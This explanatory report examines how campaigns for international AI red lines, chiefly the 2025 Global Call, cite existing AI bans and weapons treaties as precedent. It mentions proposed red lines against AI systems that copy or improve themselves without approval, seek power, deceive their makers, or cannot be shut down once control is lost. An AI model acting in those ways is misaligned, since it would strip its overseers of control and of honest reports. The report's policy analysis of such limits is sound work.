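# How campaigns for global AI red lines cite existing AI bans as precedent

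## What are AI red lines, and what did the 2025 Global Call ask for?

An AI red line is a specific prohibition on an AI use or behaviour that people judge too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Most AI regulation instead lets a company sell a risky system as long as the company tests it, documents it or warns its users. Scientists, non-profit groups and some politicians want governments to agree on red lines internationally. Rival states might never do so, but campaigners reply in part that governments have already banned certain uses of AI. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, outlaws some uses across the bloc. The best-known campaign to make this argument is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which launched at the United Nations in September 2025.

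### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* divides red lines into unacceptable uses and unacceptable behaviours. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote it with eight other members of an expert council on AI.

A use ban prohibits people or organisations from using an AI system in certain ways. A common target is social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their conduct or personal traits and treats them better or worse accordingly. A ban on social scoring binds the authority, so the software may still be able to do the scoring.

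A behaviour ban prohibits an AI system from doing something, whether or not anybody asked for it. Russell's group give the example of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that could help a user by spying on people through webcams. The ban would forbid this even if the user's request was legitimate. Regulators can enforce a use ban like other rules on human conduct, by penalising violators afterwards. For a behaviour ban, they may also need to set design requirements that developers must meet before release, because fines don't deter software.

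Neither Russell's group nor the Global Call treats capability bans as a separate kind, but some of the campaign's wording would impose one. A capability ban prohibits building or releasing AI that can do a given thing, whether or not it ever does. Under the self-replication rule from Russell's group, AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves, so a system that could copy itself but never did would comply. The same system would violate the Global Call's example, which would prohibit the development and deployment of systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without human authorisation. The campaign nonetheless lists this example under behaviours, which it describes as "what the AI systems can do".

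A law on AI and biological weapons could ban a use, a behaviour or a capability. A use ban would forbid anyone to use AI to design a pathogen. A behaviour ban would require models to refuse every request for help designing one. A capability ban would forbid the release of any model that has the knowledge to give such help. A developer might satisfy the behaviour ban by training a model to refuse, but to satisfy the capability ban, it would have to keep the knowledge out of the model or not release the model.

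Any red line has to be precise enough to test. Russell's group want the prohibited conduct to be well defined, obviously unacceptable, and unacceptable everywhere, and they concede that several of their own examples fall short. For example, whether an answer counts as advice on weapons of mass destruction depends partly on what the user already knows. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, published on the OECD's AI policy site to accompany the Global Call's launch, contrasts self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, with "power-seeking", which is hard to tell apart from an AI system's ordinary efforts to get a job done. The article also calls for developers to prove before deployment that their systems will stay within the lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from an international group of AI scientists,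 had already placed the burden of proof on developers before the campaign began.

### The Global Call

Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, announced the Global Call on 22 September 2025 at the high-level meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary. Three groups organised it, joined by twenty partner organisations, according to the launch press release, the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit that combines policy advice with technical research; The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI; and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), which Russell founded.

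The Global Call for AI Red Lines is fewer than 200 words long. Its signatories warn that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities and worsen dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment. They add that many experts expect meaningful human control to become harder in the coming years. They ask governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and they want those lines to be clear, verifiable and "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They also write that red lines "should build upon and enforce existing global frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments", which is the passage most relevant to the question of precedent.

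The campaign's statements differ on how much governments should achieve by the end of 2026. Read literally, the text of the call gave them about fifteen months to conclude an agreement with working enforcement. In the FAQ on its website, the campaign describes a more modest outcome, in which negotiations would only begin by then. The UN General Assembly might take up a resolution that welcomes a set of red lines and invites negotiations, or a group of willing states might issue a joint ministerial statement that opens talks on a binding treaty. Armangau's *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders* likewise reported that backers hoped for a resolution and the start of treaty talks. This version seems more realistic, given how long treaties take. The campaign's outline of the eventual treaty includes a list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance, and an independent body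 to oversee it.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines does not endorse a particular set of red lines, and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. Its website offers ten examples, including bans on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, on AI that passes itself off as human, and on systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them. Leaving the list open allows people who worry about autonomous weapons and people who worry about self-improving AI to sign the same petition. It also makes the appeal to existing bans harder to assess, because whether an old ban makes a new one look achievable depends on what the new one would prohibit.

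Some narrowing followed. The organisers held six workshops in five countries over the next six months and report that the same six areas of risk came up independently each time:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control
- offensive hacking
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

They take this as a sign of possible convergence, but people who attend a workshop on red lines have probably read the same earlier proposals, which weakens the evidence. In September 2026, a year after the launch, two of the three organisers went further and named a specific red line. CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself, until developers can do it safely. The signatories point out that companies building frontier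 AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, already set their own limits, and they want governments to turn those into a common threshold that independent experts verify. They cite no existing legal ban on AI in support.

Support for the Call grew moderately. At launch the organisers counted more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. (The companion article gives more than 50 organisations, possibly an earlier tally.) By mid-2026 the campaign's website showed more than 300 individuals, more than 90 organisations and 11 former heads of state and ministers. It also showed 15 winners of either a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, which isn't comparable with the original ten because that figure counted only Nobel laureates.

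The call's signatories include Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland; the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons. Another signatory, Brando Benifei, has first-hand experience of legislating AI bans, having helped steer the EU AI Act through the European Parliament as co-rapporteur. Senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed as individuals, but their employers are not on the list of organisations, though the Chinese developer Z.ai is. Because the campaign invited individuals and organisations to sign, the signatures show elite and civil-society backing but commit no government to anything.

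### The UN bodies it addressed

Three UN institutions recur in the campaign's plans. Every member state has a seat in the General Assembly, whose resolutions on subjects like AI carry political weight but are not binding. On 26 August 2025 it set up the other two through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties, first held in Geneva in July 2026 (Johnson, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who assess the evidence and present their findings to the Dialogue. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the Dialogue gives every country a voice and the Panel gives them all the same evidence.

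Neither of the new bodies can impose a red line. The Panel does not set rules or prescribe policy, Lennon and Mohamed explain in *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists two of the Call's supporters, Bengio and Ressa, as co-chairs. The Dialogue covers less than the campaign does because states kept military uses of AI out of it, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Two of the campaign's examples, nuclear command and lethal autonomous weapons, therefore belong in other forums.

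### What "precedent" means here

Lawyers and campaigners use the word "precedent" differently. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a legal precedent is an earlier ruling, which a court must follow if a higher court made it on the same point. International law has no such general rule. A judgment of the International Court of Justice binds only the parties to the case, and a treaty binds only the states that accept it. An AI ban in the European Union therefore creates no duty for legislators in Brazil or the United States.

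A political precedent is an earlier decision that people cite to show that a later one is possible or respectable. It works by persuasion, so a government may ignore it or say its own case is different. A government that dislikes the EU AI Act may cite it as a mistake to avoid.

The campaign uses the word "precedent" in this political sense for two sets of agreements. The launch press release for the Global Call for AI Red Lines cited past agreements on other dangers, such as biological weapons and human cloning. The campaign's website also cites existing texts about AI. This report uses "precedent argument" only for the appeal to AI texts, which claims that existing AI prohibitions show that further, international ones are achievable. That argument does not depend on the appeal to other dangers, or the reverse, since the biological weapons treaty might be an excellent model for AI even if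 no government had ever banned any use of AI.

Campaigners move easily between three readings of the precedent argument: that AI red lines already exist, that they are gaining momentum, and that new efforts can build on earlier ones. The Global Call for AI Red Lines uses all three when it addresses whether the world is starting from scratch. It answers, "No. Red lines on AI already exist and are gaining momentum," and ends by promising to "build upon" earlier efforts.

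On the weakest reading, "red lines already exist" means that governments have banned some use of AI, so such bans are possible. One genuine ban is enough to make this true, but it leaves open whether other states could agree to ban something else.

"Build upon" expresses the foundation claim, that states can create new red lines by extending existing texts or making them binding. A diplomat might say, "We have already agreed on this wording, so let us turn it into a treaty." This works only if the wording prohibits something and concerns the danger that the new red line is meant to address.

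The momentum claim is that each ban a government passes makes the next one politically easier to pass. "Gaining momentum" can also mean only that bans are multiplying, which can happen when countries react separately to the same fears. Better evidence for the claim would be uptake, meaning that a policymaker uses an existing AI ban as a reason for a new one. A minister's support for AI limits or red lines is not enough to count as uptake.

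*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a paper by allies of the campaign, acknowledges that existing efforts are fragmented, mostly national or regional, and often voluntary, and that few fully anticipate the risks of the most advanced systems. Existing bans still show that red lines are possible, but these gaps weaken the claim that the bans provide a foundation for global red lines, because the campaign worries most about the most advanced systems.

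## Which existing AI prohibitions does the Global Call cite, and what are they meant to prove?

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines argue from precedent mostly in the FAQ on the campaign's website. They answer the question "Are international AI red lines even possible?" mainly by citing treaties on other subjects, such as nuclear weapons and the ozone layer, and cite texts about AI when answering "Are we starting from scratch?"

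The organisers cite the EU AI Act only in the answer about starting from scratch. It is the only item in either answer that they describe as a law banning AI uses outright, so they treat Europe's bans mostly as something to build on and rely on arms control to prove that hostile states can reach agreement.

### Arms control as proof of feasibility

When the campaign launched in September 2025, it argued that red lines were feasible by citing five international precedents, none of them about AI. The organisers reproduced this argument in *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates* (2025), a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. They wrote that humanity has "consistently come together to establish binding rules" when inaction would be catastrophic. Cold War enemies negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and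 the Biological Weapons Convention. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the UN Declaration on Human Cloning of 2005 set a norm against reproductive cloning. The organisers cited the High Seas Treaty as a recent reason for optimism about diplomacy. The cloning declaration is a poor example of binding rules, because General Assembly declarations are not binding.

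One reader of the post objected to the biological weapons treaty as an example because it had no means of verification and the Soviet Union massively expanded its secret weapons programme right after signing. An organiser replied that the campaign knew this history, which was why the call mentions verification and enforcement, and offered to look into adding a caveat to the FAQ. The mid-2026 version has no such caveat, but after the sentence on biological weapons it now adds that the Chemical Weapons Convention "went further" by creating a verification body. The organisers credit that body with overseeing the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. This is a much better example for a campaign that wants enforcement, although anyone who holds an AI model can copy it, unlike a stockpile of nerve agent.

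Another reader observed that governments agreed to ban these weapons after seeing real examples of what they do, and that there is no comparable evidence yet for AI. The ozone treaty partly answers this, since governments acted on scientists' warnings before most of the harm to people had occurred. But the organisers mention only that the treaty averted a catastrophe.

By mid-2026 the campaign had also added the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017. In the campaign's view, both show that determined middle powers and civil society can produce binding agreements even when the largest military powers refuse to join. The Cold War treaties were cited for a different reason, which was that the rivals themselves took part. The newer argument fits the campaign's suggestion that an alliance of willing states could open treaty talks, but it is a weaker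 argument because the companies that build frontier AI are mostly American or Chinese. A treaty without those two governments would leave most of these companies free to build what they like at home, though member states could still restrict what the companies sell to them.

The organisers call red lines the "lowest common denominator on which states can agree", because even rivals want to avoid disasters that would cross their borders. This probably explains why they turned to weapons treaties for proof. A government can ban social scoring to protect its own citizens whatever its rivals do, but it may hesitate to limit a powerful technology unless they limit it too. Arms control negotiators have faced that problem many times, while the drafters of the EU AI Act mostly avoided it because they were legislating inside one bloc.

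AI Safety Türkiye's *Global Call for Red Lines*, which explains why the group signed the call, also cites nuclear and biological weapons treaties as evidence that countries can cooperate on global risks.

The organisers are less certain in their research plans than on their website. *AI Red Lines: A Research Agenda*, which CeSIA published in November 2025, lists as open questions what conditions made the Montreal Protocol possible and how 195 countries with very different stakes came to agree. It also lists which factors have predicted quick or slow adoption of limits on new technologies, and what to do if the plan for international red lines fails. Until someone answers those questions, the treaties show that states have sometimes agreed to prohibit dangerous things, but not how similar AI is to those cases.

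### AI texts as the starting point

Global Call for AI Red Lines calls for red lines to "build upon and enforce existing global frameworks" but does not name any. One of the organisers says the phrase refers in particular to the EU AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. Neither is global, but the campaign wants to use them as a basis for global red lines.

The FAQ has a much longer list. It starts with the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The organisers then cite a treaty from the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU) and the EU AI Act. They also list a policy plan from the Trump administration, an understanding between the American and Chinese presidents about nuclear weapons, two statements from experts and civil society, and the promises AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

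The table lists these along with the AI items that the organisers had added to the feasibility answer by mid-2026. The last column gives the reading of the precedent argument that each item would best support, assuming the campaign describes the item correctly.

| AI item | Question it answers | Campaign's wording | Reading it best supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Starting from scratch? | "explicitly calls for prohibiting" social scoring and mass surveillance | Foundation claim: wording that states could make binding |
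| Council of Europe Framework Convention (2024) | Both | "binding rules for its signatories" | Foundation claim: a treaty that states could extend |
| EU AI Act | Starting from scratch? | applications "strictly banned within the European Union" | Existence proof, and foundation claim if other states copy the bans |
| America's AI Action Plan | Starting from scratch? | "creation of an evaluation ecosystem" | Foundation claim, loosely: tests but no prohibition |
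| US–China understanding on nuclear weapons (2024) | Both | AI "should never make decisions over the use of nuclear weapons" | Existence proof: rivals agreed on a limit |
| Universal Guidelines for AI (2018) | Starting from scratch? | "an obligation to shut down any AI system" that escapes control | Foundation claim: wording without state backing |
| IDAIS Beijing statement (2024) | Starting from scratch? | "explicitly calls for several red lines" | Foundation claim: wording without state backing |
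| Seoul commitments by companies (2024) | Starting from scratch? | a pledge to "set out thresholds" | Foundation claim: voluntary limits that states could enforce |
| Companies' own safety frameworks | Starting from scratch? | rules to "restrict AI deployment or development" | Foundation claim, as above |
| AI summits, G7 Hiroshima Process, UN Global Dialogue | Possible? | "governments increasingly recognize the need" | Momentum claim |
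| Anthropic's contract dispute (2026) | Possible? | "refused to remove restrictions" | Momentum claim, weakly |
| Trump–Xi summit (2026) | Possible? | "discussed the need for guardrails" | Momentum claim, weakly |

Most of the items under "starting from scratch" support the foundation claim. The organisers confirm this at the end of that answer, where they say they want to "build upon the principles and precedents" in these texts to make a coherent, binding and universal framework. Taken together, the existing texts lack all three qualities. The UNESCO text has the support of nearly every country but is soft law, so it states norms without creating a binding duty. The AI Act is binding but regional. The company pledges cover the most advanced models, which were not the main focus of the other two texts, but depend on the companies' goodwill.

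America's AI Action Plan is the strangest inclusion because it is not a precedent for prohibiting anything. The campaign describes it as calling for a system of evaluations, on which "we can set thresholds". The plan might be useful later, since a regulator needs some way to measure a dangerous capability before banning it.

In the examples the campaign cites, governments have endorsed limits on how people use AI, but support for limits on AI systems' own behaviour and capabilities has so far come from outside government. Four of the ten possible red lines on the campaign's website carry a note about an AI text or agreement that already supports them. Two of these are bans on uses of AI. The note on nuclear command refers to the United States and China, and the note on social scoring and mass surveillance refers to all 193 UNESCO member states. The other two limit the systems themselves.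 For the red line on self-replicating systems, the organisers cite only Chinese and American scientists. For the rule that people must be able to shut down any system they lose control of, they cite the Universal Guidelines, which experts and civil society groups support.

To fill that gap, the organisers cite AI companies, which they say have begun to put behaviour bans into practice through internal rules such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Their main example is OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of a model that reaches a critical level of hacking ability until adequate safeguards exist. This is weaker than an unconditional ban because it only pauses development, and only once a model reaches that level.

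The campaign's practical plans also rely most on the companies' promises. The organisers proposed that states endorse a first set of red lines at the India AI summit in February 2026, and suggested building on the Seoul commitments. Governments would turn the companies' pledges into shared risk thresholds, then write those into national regulation and public procurement. Neither the AI Act nor the UNESCO Recommendation has a comparable role. The organisers do not suggest, for instance, that states take the EU's list of banned uses to the General Assembly, which would be the most direct way to build on it.

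The organisers also acknowledge that the companies' promises are weak. In their LessWrong post, they warned that nothing stops a company from setting its thresholds too high or not setting any, and that careful companies lose out as a result. The Seoul commitments are therefore a reason for wanting a treaty as well as a basis for one. In its launch press release, the Global Call for AI Red Lines similarly described national efforts as fragmented and insufficient for a technology that crosses borders. The organisers can consistently hold that national AI laws are a good start and that they are inadequate. But the inadequacy shows only that a global agreement would be useful, not that states would sign one.

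### What the organisers added in 2026

Every dated text in the answer about starting from scratch predates the campaign's launch. The organisers put their newer AI material in the feasibility answer, in a paragraph that begins "AI is already moving along this path." As a result, both answers now cite the Council of Europe treaty and the US–China understanding, and the campaign no longer relies only on weapons and environmental treaties to show that red lines are feasible.

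The best AI evidence in this paragraph is the understanding between the US and China that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The two presidents agreed to limit a specific use of AI even though their countries are the main rivals in the field. This makes it a better example than the AI Act for showing that international limits on AI are possible. It still leaves some doubt, because neither country gave up anything it obviously wanted, and a limit on building more powerful models would require both to give up a great deal.

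The Council of Europe treaty is weaker evidence that countries can agree to prohibit certain kinds of AI. The organisers call it the first binding international treaty on AI, then add that it "does not regulate technology" and is essentially technology-neutral. Both remarks may be accurate, but the second undercuts the treaty's value as a precedent for prohibitions.

The most unusual addition is a contract dispute. In early 2026 the AI developer Anthropic refused to drop restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter urging their own companies to uphold the same limits. The organisers present this as a sign of progress but don't explain how it bears on a treaty. The restrictions were use bans that one company insisted on and the government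 opposed. The dispute is some evidence that a company will hold to a limit when a large contract is at stake. But it is evidence against the idea that states will agree to red lines, since an international ban on autonomous weapons would need the support of the government that wanted these restrictions removed.

In the rest of the paragraph, the organisers list meetings: the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and Delhi, the G7's Hiroshima Process on advanced AI, and a 2026 summit at which Presidents Trump and Xi discussed guardrails. These meetings show that governments are talking about AI more often. To support the momentum claim, the campaign would have to show that one ban made another easier, and it does not trace any such link.

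Another 2026 addition, outside the two answers, is a more promising foundation. In March the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the chemical weapons treaty, issued a report that began to list ways people might misuse AI in that field. The campaign suggests that such work could become the basis of new red lines. States have already outlawed chemical weapons and set up an inspectorate, so they would only have to extend an existing prohibition to a new tool, without involving the AI Act or the UNESCO text.

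The organisers also wrote a new answer on what has happened since the launch. Most of it covers support and activity, including workshops, contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries, and AI chief executives calling for international oversight. One item is closer to building on an existing text. A UNESCO network of academics and civil society groups now has a subgroup on red lines, which has spent months identifying and refining candidate red lines, but UNESCO's member states have not endorsed the results. The answer also carelessly lists Pope Francis among the leaders who have voiced support for binding guardrails since the launch, though he died in April 2025, five months before the launch.

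### The longer list of national laws

The campaign's allies compiled a fuller list of examples for policy readers in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the companion article on the OECD's site. The article calls red lines "no longer a theoretical construct" and sorts its examples into government initiatives and multilateral ones.

The article is more specific than the FAQ about the EU AI Act. It lists the Act's bans on subliminal manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, some kinds of biometric categorisation, public social scoring and certain uses of real-time biometric identification. It also cites three US state measures: TRAIGA in Texas, RAISE in New York and SB 243 in California. According to the article, these together address the manipulation of children and of behaviour more broadly, unlawful deepfakes, and infringements of constitutional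 rights. Brazil's AI bill would ban the use of AI for exploitation, social scoring and autonomous weapons. The article notes that Brazil had not enacted the bill, so at that point it showed only what some legislators wanted.

China has two entries on the list. One is its AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document that recommends avoiding or strictly controlling high-risk applications. The other is a set of rules that "essentially act as prohibitions". They require companies that offer generative AI to demonstrate that their models will not produce prohibited content on sensitive topics. These are at least partly censorship rules, and few democratic governments would want to cite them. But in form they are closer to the behaviour bans the campaign wants than almost anything else on the list, because companies must show in advance what their models will not do.

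The article also cites multilateral examples. In a statement from the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU committed to identifying risk thresholds that frontier AI must not cross without effective mitigation. Under the Hiroshima Process, the G7 asked organisations not to develop or deploy AI that undermines democratic values, harms individuals, facilitates terrorism or enables crime. The article cites the Council of Europe treaty again, this time saying that it "includes a moratorium" on AI incompatible with human rights. The campaign's website does not mention a moratorium.

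The inventory is broader than the FAQ's and includes more actual legislation, which strengthens the existence proof, but its examples have little in common. They include a Texan limit on manipulating behaviour, a Chinese content rule and a Brazilian proposal on autonomous weapons. A diplomat looking for agreed wording would find it in only a few places, most clearly on social scoring. The article acknowledges that existing efforts are fragmented, frequently voluntary, and not always backed by clear definitions or robust enforcement. It concludes that the world "can still build on existing foundations", perhaps through a framework convention, a type of treaty that sets general aims and leaves the details to later agreements. It then argues that a global standard would be valuable because AI risks cross borders, competition rewards speed over safety, and the public needs grounds for trust,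 but it doesn't address whether states would accept one.

The article condenses a three-part explainer from The Future Society. The second part covers whether red lines for AI already exist in practice, with examples from multilateral bodies, regions and individual countries. The Future Society's *International AI Governance* makes a stronger claim for the series than the article does, describing it as a demonstration of red lines' "real-world implementation by governments".

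### How organisers put the argument to others

The research agenda of CeSIA, one of the organisers, calls it "essential" to show diplomats that the campaign is not starting from scratch, and refers readers to the FAQ's answer on this point. It proposes strengthening that answer with statements states have made in forums such as the UN and the OECD. It takes as its model an analysis of a UN Security Council session, which found that nearly all members support regulating AI or establishing red lines. Fast Company South Africa's *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (2025) similarly cites the Council's debate, quoting the Chinese vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu on the need to keep AI under human control and prevent lethal autonomous weapons.

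Speeches in favour of regulation support a different argument than existing prohibitions do. A government that wants AI regulated may have testing or licensing in mind rather than a ban. Speeches might still persuade a diplomat better than the AI Act would, because they show that other governments would be willing to talk, but they would show this even if no country had ever banned an AI use.

The agenda draws on European law only for its procedures and enforcement measures, and does not mention the uses of AI that Europe bans. It recommends the EU's code of practice and official guidelines as a way to keep rules up to date without rewriting the underlying law. It also treats the code's measures against non-compliant models as a starting point for deciding what to do when someone crosses a red line. This is a more modest version of the foundation claim and perhaps a sounder one, since a procedure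 for updating technical definitions could support a ban on almost anything.

For the first red lines, the agenda again draws on the companies, suggesting that campaigners start with the thresholds OpenAI and Anthropic had set for AI that speeds up AI research. It would merge these so that campaigners can eventually say that all major labs support the same minimum. One of OpenAI's tests, as quoted in the agenda, is whether a model can produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep that up for several months. Anthropic's threshold is two years of average progress within one year. Anthropic measured progress by effective training compute, which it estimated had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years' worth is 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold. The two companies are worried about the same thing but measure it differently, so merging their thresholds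 would mean choosing one measure or converting one into the other. The agenda also says that company red lines are often weak or vague, which leaves room to reinterpret them when a more powerful model arrives.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads CeSIA and is one of the campaign's lead organisers, explained in an online discussion why the call contains no specific red line. He wrote that including one would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project" and that even the core team was unsure about the wording. He thought some versions they considered would have done more harm than good, and he wants a dedicated negotiation to settle the exact language. Leaving the wording open is a sensible way to hold a coalition together, but it also suggests that the organisers had not found language in the existing texts that they were ready to adopt for the dangers that concern them most.

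The campaign's public recommendations have been mainly about design. Fast Company South Africa listed four: testable definitions, independent audits and verification, penalties and liability for violations, and international cooperation to stop companies from moving to countries with laxer rules. Extending an existing AI ban was not among them. Su Cizem, an analyst at The Future Society who helped revise the FAQ, said on the podcast Into AI Safety (*Drawing Red Lines w/ Su Cizem*) that the geopolitics were very difficult for international AI policy, but that the field was evolving fast.

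## Do other campaigns for AI limits make the same argument?

Most other campaigns for AI limits do not cite existing AI bans as precedent. Groups that campaigned against facial recognition relied mainly on human rights law. Campaigners against superintelligence (AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks) tend to cite weapons treaties or no precedent. The clearest exception is the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a Washington non-profit that approaches AI from a human rights perspective.

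### The Center for AI and Digital Policy

CAIDP's founder, Marc Rotenberg, helped draft The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Two of the twelve principles are use bans: no institution may keep a secret profiling system, and no national government may give its residents a general-purpose score. Another principle, the termination obligation, is the shutdown rule that the Global Call cites.

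The Public Voice had few AI bans to cite in 2018, a year before San Francisco passed the first American city ban on facial recognition. In its explanatory memorandum, it instead used data protection law as the precedent for the scoring ban. That law already disfavours, and sometimes prohibits, universal identifiers, which let an institution link a person's records. The Public Voice argued that a universal score would be worse because it would also settle in advance how people are treated in many areas of life. It added that competition and regulation might restrain a private company's score, but nothing would counterbalance a government's. It offered no precedent for the termination obligation and presumed that AI must stay under human control.

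Five years later, CAIDP's *The Universal Guidelines for AI After 5 Years* (2023) reported that national laws and international frameworks had come to include many of the principles. This is a kind of momentum claim, but most of the principles concern matters like transparency and accuracy, so their spread doesn't show that the prohibitions spread too.

CAIDP made the full precedent argument in *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024), which urged American lawmakers to look more closely at prohibiting unsafe AI. Randolph and Rotenberg begin with Michelle Bachelet, who called in 2019, as UN human rights chief, for a ban on AI systems that fail to comply with human rights norms. They write that her call influenced the UNESCO Recommendation. They also cite the EU AI Act, the Council of Europe treaty, and a UN resolution that asks states to stop using AI that cannot comply with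 human rights law. They describe the Council of Europe treaty more cautiously than the Global Call's allies do, saying it urges countries to consider whether they need moratoriums or bans.

The Bachelet example comes closer to supporting the momentum claim than anything in the Global Call's FAQ, because it links an earlier step to a later one. But the earlier step was an official's appeal, so at most the example shows that advocacy can lead to a prohibition, not that one ban leads to another.

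Randolph and Rotenberg also cite American product safety bans, which the Global Call does not. The Consumer Product Safety Commission banned lawn darts in 1988 after a few deaths, and the Food and Drug Administration more recently banned powdered gloves. Randolph and Rotenberg want the new AI safety institutes to be equally ready to prohibit unsafe systems. For a Congress wary of foreign rules, these bans are probably a better argument than the EU AI Act. They have two weaknesses as a model for frontier AI. Both agencies had legal powers to ban products, which the American AI institute lacked. Lawn darts had also already killed people, whereas campaigners want to prevent even the first AI catastrophe.

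By late 2026 CAIDP was arguing from the UN's own record. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, five of its staff and associates, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), discuss what the choice of the next Secretary-General means for AI governance. They credit the UN under António Guterres with a series of frameworks that "laid the foundation" for governing AI on the basis of human rights, beginning with the UNESCO Recommendation. They also cite a 2021 report by Bachelet's office, which recommended banning AI applications that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. They say that report became a basic resource for groups seeking red lines. This is almost exactly the foundation claim. But the record they list for the next Secretary-General to build on contains more institutions, assessment tools and continuing talks than prohibitions.

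### Campaigns against facial recognition

Human-rights groups have campaigned longest for bans on facial recognition and other biometric surveillance, which identifies or sorts people by their bodies. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a freedom of expression organisation, studied these efforts through interviews and expert meetings to advise future campaigners. It identified three main arguments for a ban, none of them based on precedent: the technology violates human rights, gives institutions too much power over individuals, and makes too many mistakes.

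Campaigners are wary even of the argument that the systems make mistakes, because it would no longer apply if the software improved. Some told the public that greater accuracy would only make the systems more effective at undermining people's rights. They mainly argue that the practice is wrong wherever it happens, and a ban in another city adds little to that argument.

ARTICLE 19 does use precedent in its advice on strategy. San Francisco's 2019 ban preceded others in Berkeley, Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The organisation suggests that moratoriums, court rulings and companies' decisions to stop selling a product may "pave the way" for later bans. Its claim about momentum is more detailed than the Global Call's because it identifies the intermediate steps. A moratorium, for example, gives the public time to debate a technology before it becomes routine.

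The same research contains evidence against the momentum claim. Some American cities have reversed their bans, and many of the rest have exemptions, including for criminal investigations, where a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. ARTICLE 19 warns that permissive regulation can encourage and legitimise the use that campaigners oppose. If so, a weak ban could make the next one harder to win, because officials can say they have already dealt with the problem.

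The campaigns that preceded the EU AI Act are a good test because the Global Call now cites their result. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, and Access Now, a global digital rights organization, both wanted the Act to ban biometric mass surveillance. ARTICLE 19 says such campaigns relied on rights to privacy, free assembly, equal treatment and due process. The European Parliament voted for several such bans in June 2023, but negotiators then weakened them considerably. ARTICLE 19 concluded that even the most mature and coordinated advocacy had "not resulted in red lines" in the Act. It presumably means red lines on biometric surveillance, since it acknowledges elsewhere that the Act lists unacceptable applications. Even so, ARTICLE 19, one of the groups closest to these campaigns, considers the Act a defeat, while the Global Call presents it as an achievement.

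Access Now was already relying on human rights law in 2018, when it and Amnesty International led the Toronto Declaration, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*. The declaration describes human rights law as "universal, binding and actionable". A group that takes this view has less need of AI precedents, because it can argue that existing law already forbids a discriminatory system and that a ban would only make this explicit. People worried about an AI escaping human control have no comparable body of law to apply, so they have to look for analogies.

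### Campaigns about catastrophe

Other campaigns for AI limits usually draw an analogy to nuclear weapons. The scientists who met in Beijing for IDAIS in March 2024 opened their statement by recalling that scientists and governments worked together during the Cold War to avert thermonuclear catastrophe. They proposed five red lines, covering AI that copies or improves itself without approval, seeks power, helps design weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks, or deceives its makers about any of these.

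The scientists cite no AI ban, but they base one of their five red lines on the biological and chemical weapons conventions. Under it, no AI system should substantially help anyone violate those treaties. This basis is fairly secure because states have already outlawed the weapons. The other four red lines have no such support. To make states comply, the scientists would deny global market access to countries whose rules fell short in an international audit. That would give governments a reason to join even if they found no precedent persuasive.

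Some researchers on catastrophic risk consider the existing AI bans inadequate. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the EU AI Act prohibits certain practices and that China reviews some high-risk research, but they object that such measures mostly target specific risks and may miss threats to humanity's existence. They treat the Act as evidence that new red lines are needed rather than as evidence that states would accept them. They also criticise the five IDAIS red lines as somewhat ad hoc because no theory connects them.

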